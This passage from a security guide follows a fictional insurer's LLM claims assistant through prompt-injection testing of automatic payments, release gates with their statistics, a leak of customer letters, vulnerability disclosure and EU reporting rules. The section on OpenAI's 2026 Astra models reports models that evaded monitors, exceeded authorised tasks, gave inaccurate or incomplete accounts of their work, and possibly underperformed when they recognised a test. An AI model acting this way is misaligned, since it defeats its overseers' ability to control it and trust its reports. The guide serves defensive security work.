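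Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If an attacker fails 100 times and the grader mistakes 3% of failed attempts for successes (a specificity of 97%), the chance of at least one reported success is 95%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in a popular attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. Some of the attack's apparent power came from grading errors accumulated over many attempts. People should therefore check every reported success, which is much less work than reading every reply.

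### Models that look for flaws in ordinary code

The payment tool, the login page and the program that opens attachments are ordinary software, and language models have become good at finding flaws in such code. In the Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Josh Aas dates this change to early 2026. He writes that an open-source project could expect an AI-written vulnerability report to be rubbish in 2025, but that a report received in 2026 probably describes a real bug. He doubts that human researchers would now do better than language models at reducing the number of vulnerabilities in a body of code.

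Aas, an experienced practitioner, estimates that projects with enough money and motivation might remove as many as 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026, though he says this is a guess. The figure would be hard to check because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a program contains. He advises auditing all existing code with a model and then reviewing every change, since attackers can run the same audit.

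Vulnerability reports from language models still often misjudge how severe a flaw is or whether anyone could exploit it. Suppose a model discovers that a malformed invoice crashes the program that opens attachments. An engineer can confirm the crash in minutes, but whether it matters depends on what else runs on that machine and whether the program restarts by itself. The model may have seen only the code, so someone who knows the whole system has to decide whether the crash is just a nuisance or could let an attacker in.

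Requiring a working demonstration filters out many false reports. *Co-RedTeam* (2026), a system of cooperating AI agents, runs its suspected attacks in an isolated environment and uses the results to improve them. One of its benchmarks requires a program that reproduces the flaw. The insurer should also require working demonstrations and run them only on its isolated test machines.

An AI tester can miss flaws, so a clean result does not prove that a system is secure. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recorded 400 attacks by several models on one deliberately vulnerable target. Gemini Flash-Lite, which the paper recommends as the most reliable, fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs and fell short in the rest, although the flaws were there every time. If those misses were independent, three runs in a row would all miss only about once in 300.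 But Gemini Flash-Lite never tried stolen passwords on other services, so more runs would not reveal an attack that depended on doing so. Testing with a different model, or a person, is a better way to look for such attacks.

### A complete finding for the claims assistant

The insurer's written security requirements allow the assistant to pay automatically only when the customer has supplied an invoice. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and fills in a form, including whether an invoice is attached. While reading the code, a tester notices that the payment tool relies on this answer without checking for an attachment. The scanner had sent many hostile e-mails but missed this flaw because all of them had attachments.

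The testers write 30 e-mails that have no attachment but try in various ways to make the model tick the box. They send each one ten times, resetting the payment history before every attempt, and count payments in the dummy ledger.

| Part of the finding | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain an automatic payment without an invoice |
| Conditions | An ordinary customer's account, one e-mail, no attachment, model version 4 |
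| Rate | 12 payments in 300 attempts (4%): nine from one wording, three from another, none from the other 28 |
| Consequence | Up to £200 per policy per month, and up to £10,000 a day across all policies |
| Proposed fix | The payment tool checks for the attachment itself and pays only if the invoice comes from a tradesman on the insurer's own list. A handler reviews all other claims |

The 4% average would mislead the finance director about the risk from a fraudster who knows the best wording. That wording led to payment in nine of ten test attempts, though with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The report should therefore give the rate for each wording as well as the average.

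Before anyone starts a repair, a second tester follows the written steps on a fresh copy of the system and gets the same result. She also sends 100 honest e-mails from customers who have forgotten the invoice. None leads to a payment, so the hostile wording causes the payments.

Severity is a matter of judgement. One dishonest policyholder could take £2,400 a year, and the money would go to an account in his own name, so he would be easy to find. But the attack takes no skill once the wording circulates, and each payment looks like a normal claim. The head of security might reasonably rate it high, but below a flaw that let a stranger collect the money. Since Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak quite different scores, the report should give the reasons for its rating.

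When the fix is ready, the testers repeat all 300 attempts. They also write new attacks aimed at the fix, such as attaching a blank page or a forged invoice from a tradesman on the list. The blank page should now fail. The forgery will probably succeed, but the threat model already lists this as an accepted risk, a small fraud that handlers look for in their spot checks.

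## Release gates and repeated tests in the build pipeline

The repaired payment tool now refuses a claim without an invoice, but the flaw could return if an engineer later rewrites the tool, replaces the model or loosens a filter. A regression test, which a team repeats after each change, checks whether an old failure has returned or a new one has appeared. The test does little good unless a bad result can stop the change, so organisations connect it to a release gate, which blocks a change until it meets written conditions or a named person accepts the risk. The test and the gate are usually part of the build pipeline, the automated steps that take a change from an engineer's computer to the live system.

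### Turning a finding into a test

The missing-invoice finding becomes two tests, one for the payment tool and one for the model that wrongly ticked the "invoice attached" box. The first test gives the payment tool a ticked form with no attachment and passes if the tool refuses it. The tool is ordinary code, so one run is enough and takes under a second. The second test sends the model each of the 30 hostile wordings ten times and counts the wrong ticks. Since the repair, a wrong tick no longer costs £200, but an increase in wrong ticks would show that a change has made the model easier to deceive.

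An engineer should first run each new test on the unrepaired version. If the test passes there, it can't detect the flaw it was written for. The 100 honest e-mails from the original assessment should also be in the test set, since an assistant that refused every claim would pass every attack test.

Failures in everyday use can become tests in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried a model built for long tasks and saw kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures.

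*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate for a marketing assistant. Whenever the gate stops a version, the failure leads to new test cases, as do odd results that staff get when using the assistant. The set grew from 59 to 133 cases over 38 test runs. The assistant's success rate fell as the cases became harder, so a lower score didn't necessarily mean the assistant had become worse. To compare two versions fairly, a team has to run both on the same cases.

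### Changes that should trigger a test

| Change | Example for the claims assistant | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 5, or a compressed copy of version 4 | All of them |
| Prompt | A new line asking for friendlier replies | Sampled attacks and honest e-mails |
| Tool | The payment tool starts to accept euros | All checks on payments, and attacks that aim at them |
| Permission | The assistant's account can now read complaints | Permission list, attempts to extract other customers' data |
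| Retrieved documents | A new flood policy in the document store | Searches that return it, attacks hidden in documents |
| Filter | The mail filter lets through a new file type | Attacks that use attachments |
| Supplier update | A new release of the library that reads PDFs | Attacks that use attachments, comparison of extracted text |

Prompt and document changes are easy to overlook because a claims handler can make them without an engineer. The pipeline therefore has to monitor the document store and the prompt file as well as the code.

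Training that looks harmless can also weaken a model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include fine-tuning that removes safeguards among the vulnerabilities of this stage and recommend regression tests against it. If the insurer trains version 5 on 5,000 more genuine cases, it should run the whole test set again, even if every new case is clean. It should record the hash of the model file with the results. Booth and colleagues point out that engineers can track the code that defines a model fairly completely, but the weights exist only after training, and it may be impossible to trace parts of how they were produced.

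### Three tiers of testing

Running every test on every change would be slow and expensive. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes quick tests of the ordinary code on each change, larger batches when a model or setting changes, and realistic scenarios before release. The insurer could arrange its own tests similarly.

The pipeline runs the deterministic checks, whose results don't depend on a model's choice of words, on every change. The payment tool must refuse a payment of £201, the 51st payment of the day, and any payment that lacks an attachment or uses an account number that isn't on the customer's record. The assistant's permissions must match the approved list, and the model file must carry the head of security's signature. The checks take a few minutes.

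Every night, the pipeline sends sampled attacks and legitimate e-mails to the complete test copy. It does this even when the insurer has made no changes, in case something has changed without the insurer's knowledge.

Before a major release, such as one that changes the base model or gives the assistant a new power, human testers spend several days attacking the system. The framework also suggests a shadow deployment, where the new system runs alongside the existing process so that the two can be compared. At the insurer, version 5 could process a week of real e-mails while version 4 continued to settle the claims.

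### A gate algorithm

The gate for the claims assistant could follow these steps:

1. Record the exact version of the model, prompt, tools, permissions, documents and filters.
2. Run the deterministic checks and block the change if any of them fails.
3. Run the sampled attacks and honest e-mails, and fetch the live version's results for the same messages.
4. Block the change if an attack obtains a payment that the security requirements forbid, or if another failure may be more frequent than its limit allows.
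5. Escalate to the head of security if a failure rate is within its limit but clearly higher than the live version's, or if more honest claims fail.
6. Otherwise pass the change and keep the results for the next comparison.
7. If the head of security lets a blocked or escalated change through, record the failed condition, her reason, the owner of the repair and an expiry date.

Step 4 includes the words "may be more frequent" because the measured rate can fall below the true rate by chance. Suppose the limit for wrong ticks is 5% and the model makes 23 in 585 attacks. That is 3.9%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to 5.8%, so the gate blocks the change. With 18 wrong ticks, the interval ends at 4.8% and the change passes.

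The gate needs both the limit and the comparison. With only a limit, the rate of wrong ticks could double between versions without anyone looking into it. If the gate only compared each version with the previous one, five releases could each add half a percentage point, too little to detect, and take the rate from 2% to 4.5%. Keeping results from one much older version as a second baseline would expose the drift.

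Maiorano's gate uses only fixed thresholds. It promotes a version that meets all five, rejects one that falls below 70% of any threshold, and leaves the rest to the engineers. It rejected two versions in four weeks, both because the assistant had largely stopped citing its sources. The gate would have promoted both if it hadn't measured citations, so a team has to choose its measures according to what could go badly wrong. The safety threshold would be far too lenient for an insurer. A version had to pass 95% of the safety tests to be promoted, but the gate rejected it outright only below 66.5%, so a version that failed a third of the tests would still go to an engineer for a decision.

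### How many attacks a comparison needs

Suppose that sampled attacks succeed 2% of the time against the live version and the insurer wants to notice a rise to 5%. The number of attacks it needs per version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. The 1.96 stands for a two-sided 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The 0.84 stands for 80% power, an 80% chance of noticing a rise of this size if it is real. The answer is about 585 attacks on each version. With 300, the insurer would notice the rise only about half the time, and to detect a rise from 2% to 3% it would need about 3,800.

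These figures assume that attempts are independent, but ten attempts with the same wording are not. Suppose a team tries 30 wordings ten times each, and 12 of the 300 attempts succeed in the first assessment. In a new version of the model, one wording that had never worked succeeds nine times out of ten, while the other results stay the same. The total rises from 12 to 21 successes, or from 4% to 7%, which could easily be chance. For that one wording, the rise from zero to nine successes in ten is clearly a real change, even allowing for the fact that the team compared 30 wordings. The gate should therefore compare individual wordings as well as averages.

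More tests bring more false alarms. If the insurer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Half of the false alarms would be apparent improvements, which don't block a release, but the chance of at least one false sign of worsening is still about 40%. Engineers who get a false warning every second or third release will soon stop investigating.

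| Remedy | Chance of any false alarm | Attacks on the new version | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 11,700 | Staff learn to ignore alarms |
| Use a 0.25% level for each test | 5% | 22,300 | Almost twice the computing |
| Repeat any alarming test on fresh attacks | 5% | About 16,000 | A later decision |
| Let only three tests block a release | 14% | 11,700 | The other 17 can't stop anything |

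Dividing the 5% level by the number of tests (second row) raises the attacks needed per test from 585 to about 1,110. Under the repeat method (third row), an alarm counts only if it occurs twice. A real rise must then also show up twice, so each run needs about 770 attacks to keep the overall power at 80%, but the insurer repeats a test only after an alarm. If each e-mail takes ten seconds and the insurer runs ten test copies at once, the stricter level takes a little over six hours and the repeat method about four and a half. Both fit into a night, but the repeat method is preferable because it takes less time.

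### How gates fail

**Tuning to the known tests.** An engineer whose release is blocked may edit the system prompt until the 30 wordings stop working. The score improves, but a fraudster's new wording may work as well as before. The insurer can limit this by hiding some of the test attacks from the engineers and replacing them regularly.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model scored 100% on a benchmark that used known vulnerabilities to measure its ability to attack software. Because the model might already have seen the answers, OpenAI built a private test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities.

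A release gate checks only the changes that pass through it. If the insurer rented its model, the provider could replace it without anything entering the insurer's pipeline. The nightly tests may detect the change, but by then customers are already using the new model. A contract requiring the provider to give notice of changes would help, as would automatically limiting the model to drafting replies, not sending them, if the nightly results get much worse.

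The head of security may have good reason to release a model that fails a condition. Version 5 might read handwritten invoices much better than version 4 but reveal parts of the system prompt more often than the limit allows. She could accept that for 14 days and make the machine learning lead responsible for the repair. On day 15 the pipeline should restore version 4 unless version 5 now passes, because otherwise the deadline has no effect. If she renews the exception three times, she has changed the limit without admitting it. Counting exceptions each quarter would show whether the limits are unrealistic or people are ignoring them.

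For an engineer under deadline pressure, the easiest way to get past a test with random results is to rerun it until it passes. A test with 80% power misses a real rise one time in five, so a model with such a rise has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The repeat method in the table avoids this because the team commits to two runs in advance and counts both. The pipeline should also keep every result, including those from abandoned runs.

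### OpenAI's holds in 2026

OpenAI has had written conditions of this kind since December 2023, when it published its Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Without waiting for proof that Astra had reached it, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. The framework required the company to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

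A separate two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff cleared research workloads one at a time while the largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

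Before releasing Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on one set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI released Astra despite this decline, noting that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often overall. That may be a reasonable judgement, but the insurer should decide which declines are acceptable before it sees the results, because comparing versions doesn't settle that question.

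On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to exceed its authorised tasks without asking and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult work. Persistence can conflict with staying within authorised limits, so a release gate that measured only task completion would have counted GPT-6.1 as an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but without a figure for that bar, outsiders can't judge how far short it fell.

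OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. In early tests, both resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse, and they are now less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. They also more often omit obstacles from reports on their work, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

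OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because the model's reporting was inaccurate. These published comparisons are between GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether GPT-6.2 reports more honestly than GPT-6.1 or whether OpenAI accepted a weakness it had rejected in September. Under the insurer's scheme, releasing a model with a known decline like this would require an exception with an expiry date.

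GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that this lowered its scores in some evaluations of dangerous capabilities, whether or not it consciously chose to underperform. The evidence is indirect, but a model that behaves differently when tested would undermine any release gate that relies on its results.

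### Whether gates slow delivery

Engineers complain that gates slow them down, and OpenAI's experience partly supports this. OpenAI writes that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. Customers waited until mid-November for an update planned for October. But most of this came from building missing protections and from a model that failed its tests, rather than from the time spent testing.

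Defenders of gates reply that repeatable checks speed up approval, because the person who signs can read a familiar set of results instead of starting a new investigation each time. Maiorano's study offers modest support. The marketing assistant went through more than 20 internal releases in four weeks with a gate that ran whenever engineers merged a change into the main code, and the running time grew predictably with the number of tests. A gate is therefore compatible with frequent releases, but the study had no comparison team without one, so it can't show whether the gate made those releases faster or slower.

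Whether the gate speeds up or slows down releases probably depends on what it replaces. A nightly run with a one-page result will save time if the insurer's head of security used to spend three days examining each new version, but it will add a night to each release if she used to sign the same afternoon without examining it. The insurer can find out by recording how long each change waits for tests and how long it waits for people, starting a few months before introducing the gate.

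Urgent repairs need a shorter release process. When a fraudster is already exploiting a flaw, the pipeline can run only the deterministic checks and the test for that flaw, release the repair within the hour, and run the remaining attack tests overnight.

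## Fixing, monitoring and reporting vulnerabilities after release

The release gate stops changes that bring back known failures, but the claims assistant may still have flaws that no tester thought of. The insurer will learn of some from its own alerts and of others from customers or outside researchers. Someone has to track each report until a fix has passed its tests.

### A leaked letter, from report to closure

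Suppose the insurer's assistant has been live for six weeks when Mrs Khan asks it whether burst pipes are common in her street. The reply mentions that Mr Doyle at number 12 claimed for one in March, while he was in hospital. Mrs Khan forwards the reply to the insurer's security address at 4 p.m. on a Friday.

The security specialist sends the same question to the test copy and gets a harmless answer. This doesn't refute the report, because the test copy contains only fictional customers and a clean set of policy documents. The forwarded reply is convincing enough to act on, so the duty claims manager stops the assistant from sending replies and has handlers check its drafts instead. The switch takes a minute and requires some overtime.

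Organisations now have less time to investigate a vulnerability fully before containing it, at least in ordinary software, because attackers exploit vulnerabilities sooner. The security company Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) found that the median time between a vulnerability being published and being added to CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. The list contains only vulnerabilities that attackers have used, so most flaws don't become urgent that quickly, but nobody knows in advance which ones will.

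The assistant's log lists the documents that the policy search retrieved for each reply. For Mrs Khan's reply, they included a letter from Mr Doyle. Handlers have been saving customers' letters in a shared folder that the search covers. The software lets the assistant open only the sender's own customer record, but nobody applied the same rule to the document store. The model summarised the text it received. If the letter had not been in the log, the team would have had to suspect that the model had memorised Mr Doyle's claim, which could have been among its training cases.

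The specialist now puts 20 invented letters into the test copy's document store and sends the copy 100 questions that name a street. Thirty-one replies contain details from a letter. On the live system, 14 replies drew on a real letter and five revealed personal details. She rates the finding high because any customer can exploit it, nobody can take the information back, and the daily cap limits payments but not replies. Without the log, she would have had to treat all 310 people with letters in the folder as possible victims.

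### Comparing repairs by layer

The team could repair this leak in five places. The times are estimates for a small team.

| Layer | Repair | Time needed | Durability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The search can read only the folder of approved policy documents | An hour | Holds for any wording, until someone changes the permission | Handlers' useful notes disappear from the search |
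| Application code | The software checks who owns each document before the model sees it | Several days | Holds for any wording, if the ownership records are right | Documents without a recorded owner become unavailable |
| Prompt | A new line forbids mentioning other customers | Minutes | Weak, and may change with the next model | The assistant may refuse to discuss a joint policyholder |
| Filter | A program blocks replies that contain other customers' names | A day or two | Moderate, because a description can replace a name | It blocks some plumbers who are also customers |
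| Model weights | Further training teaches the model to withhold such details | Weeks | Uncertain, and later training may undo it | Other behaviour may change, so every test has to run again |

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider word-matching filters fragile because attackers can change the script, formatting or language without changing the meaning. For example, a filter on Mr Doyle's name would let through "the man at number 12". Filters and prompt changes are still useful as temporary measures while engineers work on a code change.

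Retraining is necessary when the problem is in the model's weights. If the model had memorised Mr Doyle's claim during fine-tuning, restricting the search would not help. The insurer would have to filter replies while it retrained the model from the original base, with that case removed from the fine-tuning data.

On Friday evening an engineer moves the letters out of the shared folder and narrows the search tool's permission. She makes the same changes on the test copy and repeats the 100 questions there, but 29 replies still contain details from a letter. The search tool keeps a copy of each document's text in an index, and nobody has rebuilt it. After the rebuild, none of the 100 replies contains details from a letter. That result shows only that the leak rate is probably below about 3%, so she also lists every document in the index and confirms that they all come from the approved folder.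 The pipeline will repeat this listing after every change.

The data protection officer writes to the people whose details the assistant revealed and asks those who received the replies to delete them. Mrs Khan receives an explanation and a thank-you. On Tuesday the head of security accepts the test results, and the assistant starts sending replies again. The engineers add the ownership check the following week, in case someone widens the search's permission by mistake.

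### How many serious AI findings organisations repair

Many organisations take much longer to fix vulnerabilities, according to data from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, in which paid testers try to break into a customer's systems. In Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), 32% of findings from tests of AI applications are high risk, compared with 12% for other systems. Customers had resolved only 38.4% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest share for any type of system, according to Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products*. The share was 21% a year earlier, according to Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025).

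These rates come from the records of more than 16,500 penetration tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, described in Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026). Cobalt removed its customers' details and gave the records to Cyentia, a research firm, for analysis. In a separate survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners, which Cobalt also draws on, 57% of executives but only 15% of practitioners thought that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines. The answers show disagreement inside companies, but not how many flaws they repaired.

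The survey's figures on incidents are weaker still. Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* reports that 19% of respondents' organisations had had an AI security incident, while 18% of respondents were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer. The most common cause was "shadow AI" (staff using unapproved AI tools), at 44%, followed by data poisoning and poor handling of model output, at 41% each. But 19% of about 450 people is only 86, so the gap between 44% and 41% is about three respondents.

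The test records may not be representative, because every organisation in them chose to pay Cobalt and chose which systems to have tested. The 32% is too high for AI applications in general if customers mostly submit the ones that worry them, and too low if companies that buy tests are unusually careful. It is also a share of findings rather than of systems, so two systems with the same number of serious flaws can have different rates. An AI application with three serious flaws among ten findings has a rate of 30%, while a website with three among 25 has a rate of 12%.

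Cobalt's repair rate may partly reflect the age of the findings, since customers have had less time to repair flaws in new AI applications than flaws reported four years ago. Average repair times are misleading too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* reports that the mean time to resolve an AI finding rose from 19 to 36 days, while Help Net Security calls the figure a median. Either measure covers only the findings that were fixed, as Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) points out, and here that is well under half of the serious ones. Cobalt attributes the increase to teams taking on harder problems, but the figure would also rise if teams were finally closing old findings.

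Help Net Security says repair lags because too few people understand both security and AI systems, the repair often has to come from the model's supplier, and most AI projects are too new to have mature security processes. In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low repair rate largely to problems inside models, which customers often can't fix directly.

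That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Customers can often make a model's weakness harmless by removing a permission, and the repair rate depends on whether testers count that as a resolution. The rise from 21% to 38.4% in one year also suggests that skills and processes matter, because suppliers did not eliminate prompt injection in that time.

Cobalt has an interest in these conclusions, since it sells human-led testing and recommends it for every AI application. It reports that organisations with continuous testing programmes are 4.5 times more likely to resolve critical findings within three days. Joe Brinkley, one of its directors, gave Help Net Security the same figure but attributed it to concentrating on flaws shown to be exploitable. Well-run companies may do both and also have more engineers, so we can't tell from the figure which practice speeds up repair. Cobalt has better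 evidence that many findings go unrepaired than it has for its explanation.

### What to log and when to raise an alarm

For every message, the claims assistant's log should contain:

- the exact versions of the model, system prompt and software
- the identifier and version of each document that the search retrieved
- each tool call, with its claim number, amount and result, including calls that the tool refused
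- each human approval, with the person's name, the time and the documents they saw

Refused calls matter because a fraudster will usually fail several times before succeeding. A colleague may also have edited a policy since the reply was sent, so the document versions matter too.

Logging everything would create another store of the data attackers want. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include logs among the places from which private data can leak, and the attackers they consider include insiders who abuse access to logs. The insurer could keep the identifiers for a year but delete the full text of messages from the log after 30 days, and require two people to open that text before then. If a leak went unnoticed for more than 30 days, however, the text would no longer be in the log. In the Doyle case, investigators would know that the search had retrieved a letter in the first week, but they would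 have to look through sent mail to find out what the assistant had written.

Logs can also contain an attack. If the insurer has a second model summarise the log each morning, an instruction in a hostile e-mail may reach that model too. The second model should therefore have no tools, and a person should be able to read the original entries.

Some events, such as the fortieth payment of the day, should alert the duty claims manager immediately, at any hour. So should any access to an invented customer record that the insurer has planted and that no honest request would touch. Other events matter only when they repeat. One refused payment is probably a typing mistake, but ten from new senders within an hour suggest that somebody is experimenting. A poor result in the nightly tests can wait until morning unless unusual payments accompany it.

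An urgent alarm starts the incident response, the planned work of containing an attack, investigating it and restoring normal service. The duty manager switches off the capability involved, such as making payments or sending replies. The operations lead then saves the logs and the running versions, and cancels any key the attacker may have seen. Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the flaw. It would not have helped with Mr Doyle's letter, because every version of the assistant searched the same folder.

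### Disclosure policies, bounties and disputes over severity

Mrs Khan could report the leak easily because the insurer had published an address for such reports. The address belongs in a disclosure policy, which also explains what outsiders may test, how soon they will get an answer, and that the insurer won't take legal action against people who follow the rules. For the claims assistant, the rules might allow a researcher to attack it only through her own insurance policy, and require her to stop if she sees another customer's data and return any money she obtains. Usually she also agrees to keep the details private for a fixed period while the insurer repairs the flaw. This confidentiality is harder to arrange when the flaw is in an open-weight model, because thousands of other organisations may run copies that the developer can't update.

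A bug bounty adds a payment for each valid report. Because a researcher can rephrase a prompt injection endlessly, the insurer should pay for a consequence, such as an improper payment, rather than for each wording. If 40 people submit 40 wordings that exploit the same missing check, the insurer has one flaw to repair. It should treat later wordings that lead to the same consequence as duplicates until the repair is live.

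People will disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. For example, a researcher who extracts the system prompt may expect a reward. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang judge such a leak by the prompt's contents, so a leaked password matters far more than general advice on tone. Publishing the security requirements with the bounty rules would prevent many of these disputes.

Scoring causes further disputes. Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores, which run from 0 to 10, are based partly on how an attacker gets access, what privileges the attack requires and what damage it can do. CVSS rates the complexity of an attack only as low or high, so it can't properly distinguish a prompt that works nine times in ten from one that works once in fifty. The damage also depends on the tools connected to the model, so an injection that is only a nuisance in one company may lead to fraud in another.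 Two competent organisations can give the same flaw quite different scores, as happened with EchoLeak. The insurer should publish the measured success rate and the permissions involved next to any score.

There is little good evidence on whether bounties find more than hired testers do. Cobalt's *PTaaS Ranked 4x More Effective Than Bug Bounties for Uncovering Complex Vulnerabilities* relies on a survey of 198 of Cobalt's own testers. Half of them also work for bounty programmes, but they still have an interest in the answer, and the survey records their opinions rather than the number of flaws found. A small insurer would do well to start with an unpaid disclosure policy, because a bounty brings more reports and each one takes time to check.

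### Reporting under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware or software that a manufacturer supplies to users. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities since 11 September 2026. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

| Deadline | What the manufacturer submits |
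|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the problem and the measures taken so far |
| 14 days after a repair or workaround is available | A final report on an exploited vulnerability |
| One month after the 72-hour notification | A final report on a severe incident |

The manufacturer submits these reports once, through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which passes them to a national response team. It must also inform the users affected. The time limit starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer reasonable certainty, according to *CRA reporting obligations* by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. These rules don't require manufacturers to report a serious flaw that no attacker has exploited. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever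 is higher.

Reporting a flaw before it is fixed creates a risk that the details will spread, so the Act allows the national team to delay passing a notification to other countries on security grounds. A notification does not by itself increase the manufacturer's liability.

The Act probably doesn't apply to the claims assistant. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that guidance the European Commission adopted in July 2026 places most software that runs remotely outside the Act's scope. However, an app that customers install on their phones is a product, and so is any remote processing by the manufacturer that the app needs to perform one of its functions. If the insurer offered EU customers an app that relied on the assistant to settle claims, the assistant might fall within the Act. The guidance excludes a manufacturer's internal systems, such as customer databases, so lawyers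 could argue about whether the assistant counts as one. Banking apps may be the closest comparison, and Noerr's *EU-Kommission konkretisiert den Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the guidance discusses them separately.

Constantin points out that the Act governs products, not how an organisation deploys an agent. A company can therefore give an internal agent far too many permissions and have no duty under the Act to report the consequences.

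Other laws may still apply. Under DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, an insurer in the EU must report a major computer incident within four hours of classifying it as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Under both the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the UK's version, an organisation has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a personal data breach. If the insurer became aware of the Doyle leak when Mrs Khan's message arrived, any notification would be due by four o'clock on Monday, before the assistant was back in normal service. Addleshaw Goddard recommend deciding in advance who will assess whether to report, and recording the reasons even when the decision is not to.

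### Retiring the claims assistant

When the insurer replaces the assistant, handlers first take over or finish the open claims. The finance director then removes the assistant's access to the payment account, and the operations lead cancels its keys. The insurer cuts access before deleting the model because a forgotten copy can do little without access.

The bill of materials and the list of test machines show where to look for copies. The weights exist in several versions, including compressed ones, and the training cases may also be on an engineer's laptop or in a backup. The insurer has to delete the search index separately from the documents, as the Doyle repair showed. Deleting the 40,000 cases doesn't remove what the model learned from them, so the insurer has to delete the fine-tuned weights too. If individual files can't be deleted from a backup, the insurer can encrypt the backup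 and destroy the key once nobody needs the other contents.

Some records should be kept longer than the model. A customer may dispute a refused claim a year later, and the insurer will then need the log, the approvals and the policy document that applied at the time. Keeping the weights to rerun the decision would be less useful, because the same e-mail might produce a different answer. The claims data manager sets a deletion date for the remaining records and delays it only for claims still in dispute.

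Customers will keep writing to the old address, so the insurer should forward that mail to handlers and keep paying for the domain name. If the domain expired, a fraudster could buy it and receive customers' invoices and bank details. If the insurer had supplied an app covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, it would also have to keep reporting exploited flaws it learned of after support ended.

A week after the shutdown, the security specialist tries the old keys, requests a payment from the assistant's former account and sends a claim to the old address. The keys and the payment request should fail, and the claim should reach a person.

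## Audits, certificates and the written case for security

The insurer now has test results, release decisions, logs and repair records, but a board member who reads them still can't tell whether the claims assistant is secure enough. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and to its assumptions. Safety-critical industries have long used assurance cases for safety and call them safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

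*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It does not cover companies that build products on those models, such as the insurer. These companies can also write safety cases, often more easily, because they can make much narrower claims.

### A case for the £10,000 limit

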